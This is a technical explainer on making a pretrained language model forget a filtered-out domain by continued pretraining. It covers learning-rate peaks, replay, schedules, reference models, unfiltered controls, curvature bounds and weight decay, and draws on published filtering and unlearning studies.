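# Using learning rate, replay and schedule to make a language model forget a removed domain

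## What it means to train a model further so that it forgets a domain

Continued pretraining means training a pretrained language model further on large amounts of raw text. Developers mostly use it to bring a model up to date or to add a language or skill, and they choose the training settings so that the model keeps its older abilities. It could also be used to make a model forget a subject. If a developer filters that subject out of the text and trains on the rest, the model's ability in it may decline. The speed of the decline depends partly on the same training settings, which developers have so far chosen to prevent forgetting.

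In practice, a developer starts with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and tests show that the model performs well on a subject the developer wants removed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and filtered medical text out from the start of training in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. This remains the standard for judging cheaper methods, but doing it for a finished model would mean paying for all of pretraining again. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) faced this cost in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, where they wanted models that produced less hateful text. Besides training a model on filtered text throughout, they trained an existing model of 355 million parameters on the filtered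 text for another 30,000 steps.

In what follows, the removed domain is the subject whose text the developer filters out, and the retained text is everything left after filtering.

### How pretraining works

Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The training program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A higher loss means worse prediction. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats.

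Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, trained a model of 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text. Its loss on held-out text from the same collection was 2.17 nats, which means that it gave the right token a probability of about 11 per cent, as a geometric average. Their model of roughly 10 billion parameters reached 1.75 nats, or about 17 per cent. A rise of 0.1 nats cuts this average probability by about a tenth.

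At each training step, the program takes a batch of text, computes the loss and its gradient, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. In the experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues, a batch held 1,104 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.3 million tokens, and one pass through their 300 billion tokens took about 132,000 steps. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and its highest value in these experiments was 0.0003.

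An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, and the usual one for language models is AdamW. It keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. A weight with small, steady gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large, steady gradients, and the distance depends mainly on the learning rate. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly towards zero at every step, by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a fixed constant. Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, set that constant to 0.1, so at a learning rate of 0.0003 each step shrinks the weights by 0.003 per cent. This adds up over tens of thousands of steps, and raising the learning rate makes the decay stronger.

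The learning rate does not stay fixed during pretraining. In the warmup it climbs in a straight line from near zero to its peak, usually over the first 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the steps. Then comes the cosine decay, which takes its name from the shape of the curve: the rate barely falls at first, falls fastest around the midpoint and flattens out near the end, typically at a tenth of the peak. GPT-3, Chinchilla and LLaMA all followed this pattern by the account of Gupta and colleagues. The high rate in the early and middle part lets the weights travel a long way. The low rate at the end lets them settle, and the loss drops further as they do. Lowering the rate for this purpose goes by the name of annealing. (The word has a different sense in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained on filtered text from the start, where it means a final phase of training that follows the first 500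 billion tokens.)

A finished checkpoint thus comes from the flat end of the learning rate curve, where the rate is lowest. Anyone who resumes training has to choose what learning rate to use.

### Forgetting as a fault

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of a neural network's earlier abilities when it continues training without the data that taught them. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model of 2 million parameters trained on four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time the model moved on to a new one. Although nothing in the training penalised correct answers to the old problems, learning the new task changed weights that the old tasks depended on, and there were no old examples to counteract those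 changes.

Most developers consider this forgetting to be damage. Ibrahim and colleagues compared their models with one trained from scratch on the old and new text together, and by that standard any lost ability is a defect. They wrote that learning from new text "must not come at the cost of erasing most existing knowledge". But they also wanted the model to learn the new text well, and the low learning rate of a finished checkpoint makes updates small, so the model adapts slowly.

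Their recipe first rewarms the model, raising the learning rate from the low value at which pretraining ended to a new peak, and then lowers it again with a second cosine decay. It also uses replay, which mixes data from the earlier training into each batch of new data. At 5 per cent replay, one sequence in twenty comes from the old collection. Ibrahim and colleagues settled on 5 per cent when the new text was also English and on 25 per cent when they switched the model to German. Laboratories have used the approach at larger scale. Ibrahim and colleagues report that when DeepSeek continued training DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens to improve its coding, it used 30 per cent replay and started from a checkpoint whose learning rate had not yet decayed.

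### Turning the settings round

Three settings in the recipe affect forgetting: the peak learning rate, replay and the schedule. To keep old knowledge, the advice is to moderate the peak, so a developer who wants the model to forget would raise it. Replay protects whatever the replayed text contains, so the developer would exclude the removed domain from that text completely. The developer would also keep the learning rate high for longer and delay the final decay until the model's knowledge of the domain had faded.

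Each choice follows from experiments on how to avoid forgetting. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, found that their models forgot more of the Pile when the learning rate peaked higher, so a developer can lower the peak to limit forgetting or raise it to increase forgetting. Raising the peak does not target a particular domain, however. The learning rate scales the update to every weight in the model, and weight decay shrinks all of them. No part of the optimizer has information about which weights matter for medicine and which for French grammar.

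In a control experiment, Gupta and colleagues took a model pretrained on the Pile, rewarmed the learning rate, and continued training on the Pile. The model's loss on the Pile rose even though the subject matter had not changed, and it did not appear to recover over the 50 billion tokens of the run. So part of what looks like forgetting in these experiments is general disturbance from the rewarming itself. A developer who saw the loss on medical text rise after a rewarming could not conclude that the model was losing medicine in particular, because the loss on everything else may have risen by as much.

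The useful goal is therefore selective forgetting: prediction on the removed domain should get worse by much more than prediction on everything else. The fall in capability outside the removed domain is the collateral loss. Rathi and Radford set a strict version of this goal when they tried to keep medicine out while preserving biology, which shares much of its vocabulary and many of its facts with medicine. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), which proposes a test for the removal of factual knowledge, points out that a developer can list what a model should forget but not what it should keep, since that is everything else the model knows. Damage that spreads from the forgotten facts to related ones is called over-forgetting.

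There is some reason to think a network can forget selectively. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), an early study of selective forgetting in deep networks, compared an original network with one retrained without the data to be forgotten. The loss on the remaining data was almost flat along the straight line between the two sets of weights, so in principle the original weights could be moved to the retrained ones with almost no increase in that loss. But finding the line required the retrained network, which is too expensive for the developer in the practical case, and a higher learning rate does not direct the weights along it.

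In continued pretraining, only the text can make the forgetting selective. Training on the retained text repeatedly repairs the abilities it exercises, while the removed domain gets no such repair. A high learning rate could help only by widening this difference, not by increasing the damage everywhere.

### How much direct evidence there is

Searches of preprints and the open web found no study that tunes peak learning rate, replay and schedule to make a language model forget one topic. Claims about the method are therefore inferred from related experiments, which differ from the practical case in important ways.

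Using catastrophic forgetting on purpose is an established idea in machine unlearning, the field that tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) proposed a baseline called CF-k, which freezes all but the last k layers of a network and trains those layers on the remaining data, in the hope that the network forgets the removed data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) tested a version that trains for 1,000 steps on the remaining data. Both papers treat training without the removed data as a reasonable minimum, but because they kept the original training procedure, they provide little evidence about which settings would speed up forgetting.

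*Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) comes closest to using a schedule chosen for forgetting. It starts with a high learning rate "to promote model forgetting", then lowers the rate to zero on a cosine schedule so that the network can recover. The networks classify images, though, and training lasts five passes through the data. The method also trains on altered versions of the images to be forgotten, and in some settings it resets the last layer first, so the result can't be attributed to the high learning rate alone.

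Most research on unlearning in language models has taken a different approach. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) did vary the learning rate, but for methods that work on an explicit set of text to forget. Its sweep for a single unlearning request ran from 0.000003 to 0.000006, between a hundredth and a fiftieth of the peak rate in the experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia and Nguyen, 2026) is closer to the practical case because its method does not need direct access to the text to be forgotten, but the method relies on auxiliary information and on setting selected weights to zero. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) included a model trained only on retained data, but used it as a reference for retention rather than as one of its four baselines for forgetting. Its designers evidently did not expect such training to remove much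 by itself.

The nearest precedent comes from attempts to make models less toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) pretrained GPT-2 further on the non-toxic part of a corpus, and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) raised the question of whether filtering at every stage would work better than trying to make a model "forget" late in training. In 2022 Wang, Ping and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, extended the late approach to models from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. They also varied the training text and the number of passes through it.

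In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, training on non-toxic text cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 51 to 33 per cent when the prompt was harmless, but only from 90 to 79 per cent when the prompt was itself toxic. The training changed the model's default behaviour much more than its ability to produce toxic text when prompted, and that ability is what matters for a removed domain. Longer training also reduced general accuracy. When the 530-billion-parameter model was trained for five passes instead of three on filtered text it had generated itself, overall toxicity fell from 43 to 39 per cent, but average accuracy on nine general tasks fell from 62.6 to 58.8 per cent.

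Experiments that vary the learning rate and replay in continued pretraining measure how much a model forgets of the whole earlier collection, not of one subject within it. The models were also small, with about 400 million parameters in the comparisons of peak learning rates by Gupta and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues, and 6 million in those by Marek and colleagues. Continuing on filtered text of the same kind changes the data much less than switching from English to German, which replaces nearly all of it. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. Ibrahim and colleagues found that forgetting grows with the size of the change, so a model should lose a filtered subject more slowly than it loses English while learning German, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

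Rathi and Radford are pessimistic about any late intervention because, they write, a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. The unlearning results they cite are for methods whose effects can be undone by a few steps of hostile retraining. They did not test a long run of continued pretraining on filtered text, and their conclusion may or may not extend to it.

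## Setting the target and the measures before training

Before training, a developer trying this on a real model has to set numbers for how badly the model should predict the removed domain by the end and how much damage elsewhere is tolerable. Medical loss can rise for more than one reason, and a developer who picks the measure after the run can interpret almost any result as success.

### The level of a model that never learned the domain

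The target is the loss that a reference model, a comparable model that never trained on the domain, has on text from that domain. Chance-level loss is too high a target, since a model that guesses uniformly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. A model that has never read a medical page has a far lower loss on medical text, because most of the words are ordinary English and much of the rest is chemistry or statistics.

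A model trained on filtered data can still have considerable ability in the removed domain. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text after cutting documents about the programming language Rust to 3 per cent of their usual share. The model predicted the right token 52 per cent of the time at points in Rust code that require knowledge of the language, compared with 76 per cent for a model trained on unfiltered text. When it wrote small Rust functions, 18 per cent of its attempts compiled, compared with 45 per cent for the unfiltered model.

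They also trained chess models only on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models gave the top rank among the legal replies to the player's actual move in 65 to 68 per cent of games, nearly as often as ordinary models (68 to 71 per cent). The rule that a player must answer a check was harder to learn from other positions. A chess model that saw replies to check as input, but never had to predict them, put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check. So a reference model can have most of one part of a domain and almost none of another.

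Pushing the loss far above the reference level is no improvement. Rathi and Radford applied RMU, an unlearning method that steers a model's internal representations of the unwanted text towards a random direction. Medical loss rose to 10.73 nats, three times the loss of a model trained with medical tokens removed, and close to that of a uniform guess. It then fell steeply within a couple of steps of retraining on medical text. A model that had never learned the domain would not behave this way, so a developer who sees a loss well above the reference should suspect that the model is suppressing its knowledge of the domain.

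The reference also has to match the model in general ability. Marosi and Antal compare models at equal background loss, meaning the loss on text outside the withheld skill. In chess, as background loss fell from 2.6 to 1.8 nats, a model that never trained on replies to check had its odds of choosing a legal reply drop by a further factor of four relative to a fully trained model's. A weak reference would therefore understate the gap for a strong model.

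Small models may be able to stand in for a full-size reference, which the developer hopes to avoid training. Marosi and Antal removed some of a skill's training examples and measured how much further background loss had to fall before the skill reached a given level. For chess models trained on a tenth of the skill's examples, this delay was 0.29 to 0.49 nats, and it barely changed between 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters. On web text, the delays in models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters predicted those of six skills at 7 billion with a mean error of 0.058 nats. A developer could train two small models, one with the domain and one without, and use the gap between them to estimate the gap at full size. This is an inference, though, because the six web-text skills kept 5 to 30 per cent of their examples, and complete removal may scale differently.

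### The share of the gap closed

With a reference in hand, progress has a simple measure:

share of the gap closed = (loss after − loss before) / (reference loss − loss before)

All three losses are on held-out text from the removed domain. A value of 0 means nothing has changed, and 1 means the model predicts the domain as badly as the reference does.

The experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues provide everything the formula needs if the Pile is treated as the removed domain. They took models pretrained on the Pile, rewarmed them to the original peak learning rate and continued training on different text without replay. One set of runs switched to SlimPajama, a newer, deduplicated English collection, and another to German web text. They also trained models from scratch on the new text alone, which can serve as references.

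| Model and switch | Pile loss before | Pile loss after | Reference | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 million parameters, to SlimPajama | 2.17 | 2.44 | 2.51 | 79% |
| 405 million parameters, to German | 2.17 | 3.56 | 3.97 | 77% |
| 10 billion parameters, to SlimPajama | 1.75 | 1.98 | 2.08 | 70% |

In the top row the loss rose by 0.27 nats out of a possible 0.34. The German run raised it five times as much, yet closed about the same share, because a model trained only on German is also much worse at the Pile. (Mixing even a little of the Pile back in shrinks these rises sharply.)

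The published losses are rounded to two decimals. Rounding alone means the top row's figure could be anywhere between 76 and 82 per cent, so its two-point lead over the German run is not meaningful. The larger model's 70 per cent could be 67 to 73, which is still lower than the smaller model's figure, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that larger models forget less by default. Two sizes are too few to extrapolate safely to the models that companies deploy, but the trend is unfavourable for a developer who wants forgetting.

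The formula also works on test scores, but only where the reference model is clearly worse than the starting model. After the switch to German, the average score on a set of English benchmarks fell from 33.95 to 29.20, and the German-only reference scored 27.74. The drop is 76 per cent of the gap between the starting model and the reference, almost the same share as the loss gives. After the switch to SlimPajama, the score rose to 34.93. The reference scored 34.11, slightly above the starting model, so the formula gives a meaningless share of over 600 per cent. A developer should check that the condition holds for every test before relying on the formula.

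These percentages are not forecasts for a filtered topic, because the runs dropped a whole corpus or language. In the English switch, the gap probably reflects differences in mixture and format as much as missing knowledge. SlimPajama and the Pile share sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv, so the SlimPajama reference had learned many of the same subjects.

The references were also trained on fewer tokens, 300 billion (200 billion for German) compared with a total of 600 billion (500 billion for German) for the continued models. A SlimPajama model trained for as long as the continued one would probably predict the Pile somewhat better. If it had reached 2.48 nats, for example, the same run would have closed 87 per cent of the gap. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by training the reference on the same total number of tokens as the continued model.

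### Separating the missing text from the schedule

The result includes both loss on the removed domain and collateral damage, which appears as higher loss on retained text or lower general test scores. Gupta and colleagues saw loss rise when they rewarmed a model on the same text it had trained on, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the filtering.

The remedy is to run an unfiltered control. This is a second run from the same checkpoint, with the same schedule and number of steps, on text with nothing removed. Suppose the measurements were as follows (the numbers are invented).

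| Held-out text | Before | After, unfiltered control | After, filtered run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.20 | 2.26 | 2.40 |
| Biology | 2.30 | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| General | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.05 |

Medical loss rose by 0.20 nats in the filtered run. It rose by 0.06 in the control run, which still trained on medical text, so the schedule accounts for 0.06 of the increase and the missing domain for the other 0.14. If the reference model's medical loss were 2.60, the filtered run would have closed 50% of the gap, with 35 of those percentage points due to filtering. Loss on general text rose by 0.05 in both runs because of the schedule. Loss on biology rose by 0.05 because of the schedule and by another 0.06 as spillover from filtering out medicine.

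The subtraction can mislead when the control improves. For example, if further training on medical text lowers the control's medical loss to 2.12, a filtered run that stays at 2.20 will look 0.08 nats worse than its control without having forgotten anything. Forgetting requires both a rise from the starting value and a difference from the control, so a developer should report both.

A single control also can't show whether a higher learning rate helped. To test that, the developer needs to run both the filtered training and its control at two peak learning rates, four runs in all. If the difference between filtered and control is 0.14 nats at the high peak and 0.05 at the low one, the high peak has sped up the forgetting of medicine in particular. If the difference is the same at both, the higher rate has only added general damage. This is the most direct test of the idea, though the extra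 runs take more compute.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) used the reverse of this design. It gave identical further training to two models of 3 billion parameters, one pretrained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and compared them on held-out laboratory tests of viral and non-viral proteins. The unfiltered model's rank correlation was higher by 0.063 on the viral tests, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.033 to 0.097. On the non-viral tests it was higher by 0.010, and the interval included zero. Because the filtering came before the shared training, the results are only weak evidence about forgetting. The comparison is still set up the right way, with one difference between the runs and separate results for inside and outside the domain.

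The timing of measurements also matters. When Ibrahim and colleagues started at the peak learning rate without a warmup, loss spiked and then recovered, and after 50 billion tokens the runs with and without a warmup looked much alike. A developer who measured during the spike would have recorded forgetting that soon went away. Developers should compare the filtered run with the control at the same step, and again after annealing.

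### Plotting forgetting against damage

Final losses alone don't show how a run reached them. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) plots loss on the removed domain against loss on retained text, with a point for each checkpoint and a line for each run. The paper tests Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which reserves a few attention heads and neurons for the unwanted subject. During training, text labelled as that subject updates only the reserved weights, and afterwards the developer sets those weights to zero.

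The main SGTM experiment used models of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The aim was to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens. The comparison runs used a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The methods need to be compared at equal loss on retained text, because a model that is worse at everything also has a high biology loss. At any given loss on general text, SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filter. SGTM was also ahead when the methods were compared at equal loss on neighbouring subjects. In that comparison the weak filter beat the strict one, which had removed articles on those subjects.

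Those runs trained from scratch, so their lines begin with high loss on both axes and move down as the model learns. A continued run would start near the bottom left, with low loss on both. Ideally, its line would go straight up towards the reference model's loss on the removed domain, without moving right. If a schedule merely disturbs the model, the line would move up and to the right, and the line for its unfiltered control would be nearly the same. Annealing should move the line back to the left as the weights settle. One of the most useful things the plot can show is how far the removed-domain loss falls during annealing.

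Rathi and Radford used the same kind of plot to choose a filter. They varied their classifiers' threshold to remove between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. Removing individual medical tokens produced the same medical loss as removing whole documents, but did less damage to the model's performance on biology.

An average loss can still be misleading, because a few tokens to which the model gives almost no probability can raise the mean while most of the subject remains easy to predict. To guard against this, Shilov and colleagues trained a small correction to the model's output scores before measuring, so that tokens with artificially tiny probabilities could not inflate the result. They also examined the loss token by token and found that SGTM had raised it broadly across the biology text. Both checks would suit a continued run,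 especially one that adds a suppression method to the schedule.

### Converting loss into pretraining compute

Nats are hard to interpret because the scale isn't even. As Shilov and colleagues point out, bringing a loss from 10 down to 9 takes far less training than bringing it from 3 to 2. Rathi and Radford therefore translated each loss into the amount of pretraining that would produce it on unfiltered text. The conversion works like this:

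1. Train unfiltered models at several sizes and record the compute and the medical loss of each.
2. Join the points on a graph with logarithmic axes, where loss falls roughly as a power of compute.
3. Take the medical loss of the filtered model, read off the compute at which an unfiltered model would have had that loss, and divide by the compute the filtered model actually used.

At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents gave a figure of about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. The difference between 1/30 and 1/7,000 is much easier to grasp than the corresponding difference in nats.

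Rathi and Radford also tried starting the filtering partway through pretraining, in models of up to 521 million parameters. Starting 40 per cent of the way in made filtering about ten times less effective. A finished checkpoint is a more extreme case, since all its pretraining was unfiltered. But their late-filtered runs had no rewarming or extra training at the end, so they don't show how much of the lost effectiveness a long continued run could recover.

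The same conversion, applied to general text, puts a price on collateral loss. Shilov and colleagues fitted their curves to four models of 34 to 254 million parameters and reported how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match each result:

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
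| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A penalty of 95 per cent is a twentyfold slowdown, and 99 per cent is a hundredfold slowdown. The strict filter's penalty on neighbouring subjects was more than nine times the weak filter's, for almost no extra loss of biology. The numbers for general knowledge are negative because the filtered runs took the same number of steps, so other articles filled the space that biology had left. Continued pretraining on filtered text would give the same small gain, which could mask some of the damage from a high learning rate. That is another reason to compare retained loss with its starting value as well as with the control.

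The losses reported by Ibrahim and colleagues allow a rough version of the conversion. Their larger model had about 24 times the parameters of the smaller one and trained on the same 300 billion tokens of the Pile, so it used about 24 times the compute. Its loss was 1.75 nats, compared with 2.17 for the smaller model. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about −0.07. By that law, the small model's loss of 2.44 after the SlimPajama run corresponds to 18 per cent of its original pretraining compute, and the reference's loss of 2.51 corresponds to 12 per cent. So a run that closed 79 per cent of the gap in nats left the model with about one and a half times the reference's equivalent compute. The curve is fitted to only two points, and both converted losses lie outside its range, but the calculation shows why a developer should not treat the last fifth of the gap as negligible.

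### What to hold out

The measures need at least three sets of text that stay out of training and replay. Rathi and Radford used PubMed articles for the removed domain, biology papers from bioRxiv for its nearest neighbour, and papers from arXiv and PhilPapers for general text. The neighbour matters most for judging selectivity because damage from the filter should appear there first. Shilov and colleagues divided text the same way for biology, with medicine, chemistry and earth science as neighbours and 5,000 held-out articles in each subcategory.

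Source labels alone don't give clean sets. Rathi and Radford used a language model to remove non-medical documents from the medical set and medical documents from the others, then removed stray tokens. They also wrote a definition of medicine that includes virology, human physiology and medical genetics, and excludes epidemiology, psychiatry and childcare. If a developer skips this step, the filter and the test set will use different boundaries, and the mismatch will look like leakage or spillover.

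Evaluation should include tests of what the model can do as well as loss on text. After filtering, Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two medical exams, while their scores outside biology and medicine held up. The smaller models were too weak for such exams to show a difference, so Rathi and Radford relied on loss at those sizes.

Measured forgetting can also depend on the question format. In one of the filtering setups in *Deep Ignorance*, multiple-choice questions and cloze questions, which score the text of each answer instead of its letter, gave different estimates of how much hazardous biology the model knew. The same experiments illustrate why developers should measure general ability along with forgetting. The simplest and strictest filter lowered the hazardous-knowledge score most, but it also lowered general benchmark scores by a little under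 one percentage point. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the limit the developer set before the run. Developers who tune the learning rate on these benchmarks should hold out part of each for the final measurement, because settings chosen on a test set will look better on it than they are.

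## Why a model loses knowledge it no longer trains on

A filtered run doesn't train the model to be wrong about medicine. Medical loss rises only if the weights change in ways that affect medical predictions. Gradients from the retained text cause much of this change, and gradient noise and weight decay add to it. How much the loss rises also depends on how many weights medicine shares with the retained text and how much spare capacity the model has.

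### Gradients from the retained text

By the end of pretraining, the gradients from different subjects nearly cancel. Suppose that 5 per cent of the pretraining text was medical. The total loss is then 0.05 times the medical loss plus 0.95 times the loss on everything else, the retained loss. Once the total loss has settled, its gradient is close to zero, but the medical gradient need not be. The retained gradient is then about 1/19 of the medical gradient, with the opposite sign. When the developer filters out the medical text, training follows only the retained gradient, so a small step that lowers the retained loss raises the medical loss.

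The forgetting follows from how the losses on each subject add up to the total loss. This explanation is exact only for plain gradient descent from a fully settled checkpoint, so it is an approximation for a real model. How much the model forgets depends on how much the subjects compete. If one set of weights can predict both medicine and everything else well, the gradient from each is near zero, and dropping the medical text changes little.

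Each batch is also only a sample, so its gradient differs from the average over all the retained text, and the differences push weights in random directions. AdamW can move even weights that the retained text hardly uses, because it can turn tiny random gradients into steps of nearly normal size. During pretraining, medical text would have corrected any drift in the weights that medicine needs, but a filtered run has no medical text to do this.

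Random steps partly cancel, so the distance a weight drifts grows with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. When Ibrahim and colleagues switched to SlimPajama, they trained for 132,366 steps on a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003. Ignoring weight decay, this schedule would move a randomly pushed weight about six times as far as a constant rate of 0.00003 would.

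### When movement becomes forgetting

The same movement can destroy a great deal of knowledge or almost none. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, derived a simple approximation for a network that learns one task and then another:

1. Expand the old task's loss around the weights at which training on it ended. The new value is roughly the old value, plus the slope times the change in the weights, plus half the curvature times the square of that change.
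2. Drop the slope term, because training on the old task ended near a minimum, where the slope is close to zero.
3. What remains is the forgetting: rise in old loss ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H Δw.

Here Δw is the change in the weights, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. The rise in the old loss is at most ½ λ ‖Δw‖², where λ is the largest curvature in any direction and ‖Δw‖ is the length of the change.

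Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this bound on small networks that classified handwritten digits, creating new tasks by rotating the images or scrambling their pixels. They varied the learning rate, its decay, the batch size and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The bound correlated closely with the measured forgetting. They also trained two tasks in sequence, each in either a "stable" regime, which favours flat minima, or a "plastic" one, which does not. Forgetting of the first task was 1.6 when both tasks used the stable regime, 4.8 when only the second used the plastic regime, 12.5 when only the first did and 19.4 when both did. The regime used for the first task mattered more, but a developer who starts from a finished checkpoint can no longer change how that earlier training was done.

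The bound is loose for large models. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that in a space with many dimensions, a random change is almost perpendicular to any one direction, including the one with the highest curvature. Forgetting from a random change then depends more on the average curvature than on the maximum, so if most directions are flat, the change causes little forgetting for its size.

The approximation also assumes small weight changes, but continued pretraining can move weights a long way. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that the bound is vacuous under arbitrarily large changes, which occur in the networks it studied. Curvature and forgetting still correlated clearly in those networks, across sizes and training regimes. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying the directions that cause forgetting than for predicting how much a model will forget.

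Step 2 drops the slope because the model was trained on the old task alone until its loss settled. In practice, the model was trained on a mixture that included the removed domain, so the slope of that domain's own loss need not be zero, and the loss may start to rise sooner than the squared term implies.

To make a model forget one domain, the developer has to move the weights in directions where the removed domain's loss has high curvature and the retained loss has low curvature. Suppose (with invented numbers) that medical loss, the one to be raised, has a curvature of 8 along direction A and 0.1 along direction B, while retained loss has 0.2 along A and 6 along B. The weights should then move along A.

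| Movement | Rise in medical loss | Rise in retained loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 along A only | 0.160 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 along B only | 0.002 | 0.120 |
| 0.2 along both | 0.162 | 0.124 |
| 0.4 along both | 0.648 | 0.496 |

Doubling the movement in both directions quadruples both loss increases and leaves their ratio unchanged, so a higher learning rate isn't selective by itself. The retained text can make the movement selective because its gradients keep pushing the weights back along B, where retained loss is steep, and barely resist movement along A. If these gradients held the movement along B to 0.05 while the weights moved 0.2 along A, retained loss would rise by about 0.012 nats and medical loss by 0.160.

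This requires some directions that matter for medicine and little else. The number of such directions in a language model has to be measured in language models, because it can't be inferred from curvature measurements on digit classifiers.

### How much one step can do

The learning rate and the text also limit how much a model can forget in a single step. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, proved the following bound for plain gradient descent:

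rise in old loss per step ≤ C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the model's loss on the current training batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The proof assumes that the inputs and weights stay within fixed limits and that the activation functions are smooth. It first shows that the change in any old prediction depends on the learning rate and the size of the training gradient, then shows that the gradient is at most a constant times the square root of the loss. At small learning rates, the first term dominates.

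Prashant and colleagues used the bound to design FINCH, a schedule that sets the learning rate in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the loss. The rate is low on batches the model predicts badly and rises as the loss falls. They tested it by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. They measured forgetting as the average change on four general tests, including MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects.

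| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy on the new facts | Change on MMLU | Average change on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −19.6 | −9.6 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8 | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | −0.8 | +0.1 |

The small learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, but the model also learned much less. FINCH matched ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts with almost no forgetting. Across six combinations of model and task, scores on the general tests fell by a total of 61.9 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 after FINCH. The results suggest that large steps on unfamiliar text cause much of the forgetting.

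Familiar text should therefore cause little forgetting. The bound supports this only weakly, because doubling the loss raises its main term by 41 per cent, while doubling the learning rate doubles it. The proof gives a stronger reason. The loss on a text is the sum of the text's own unpredictability, which no model can remove, and the gap between the model's predictions and the true probabilities. The average gradient depends on the gap. On familiar text the gap is small even if the loss is still about 2 nats, so the gradients mostly cancel over many batches and leave noise. Medicine-free web text of the kind the model has already seen moves the weights little in any consistent direction.

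Reversing FINCH by raising the learning rate on high-loss batches would allow more forgetting per step but not guarantee it, because the bound on forgetting is only an upper limit. A large step in a direction where medical loss is flat leaves medical knowledge intact, however high the bound. Prashant and colleagues say that they did not set out to show that the bound is tight. They proved the bound for plain gradient descent and ran their experiments with AdamW.

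The bound is the same for every kind of old knowledge, and the 9.6-point fall after ordinary fine-tuning was an unintended side effect. FINCH's schedule would also have little effect in pretraining, where the loss changes slowly. A drop from 2.5 to 2.0 nats would raise its learning rate by only 12 per cent.

### What weight decay does to unused weights

Weight decay doesn't depend on the text. If no gradient maintains a weight, the fraction left at the end is roughly e^(−total decay), where the total decay is the decay constant (0.1 in Gupta and colleagues' experiments) times the average learning rate times the number of steps. For a cosine schedule, the average learning rate is halfway between the peak and final rates, ignoring the short warmup. The table applies this formula to Ibrahim and colleagues' learning rates and 132,366 steps.

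| Learning rate | Average | Total decay | Share of the weight left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Cosine, 0.00015 to 0.000015 | 0.0000825 | 1.09 | 34% |
| Cosine, 0.0003 to 0.00003 | 0.000165 | 2.18 | 11% |
| Cosine, 0.0006 to 0.00006 | 0.00033 | 4.37 | 1% |

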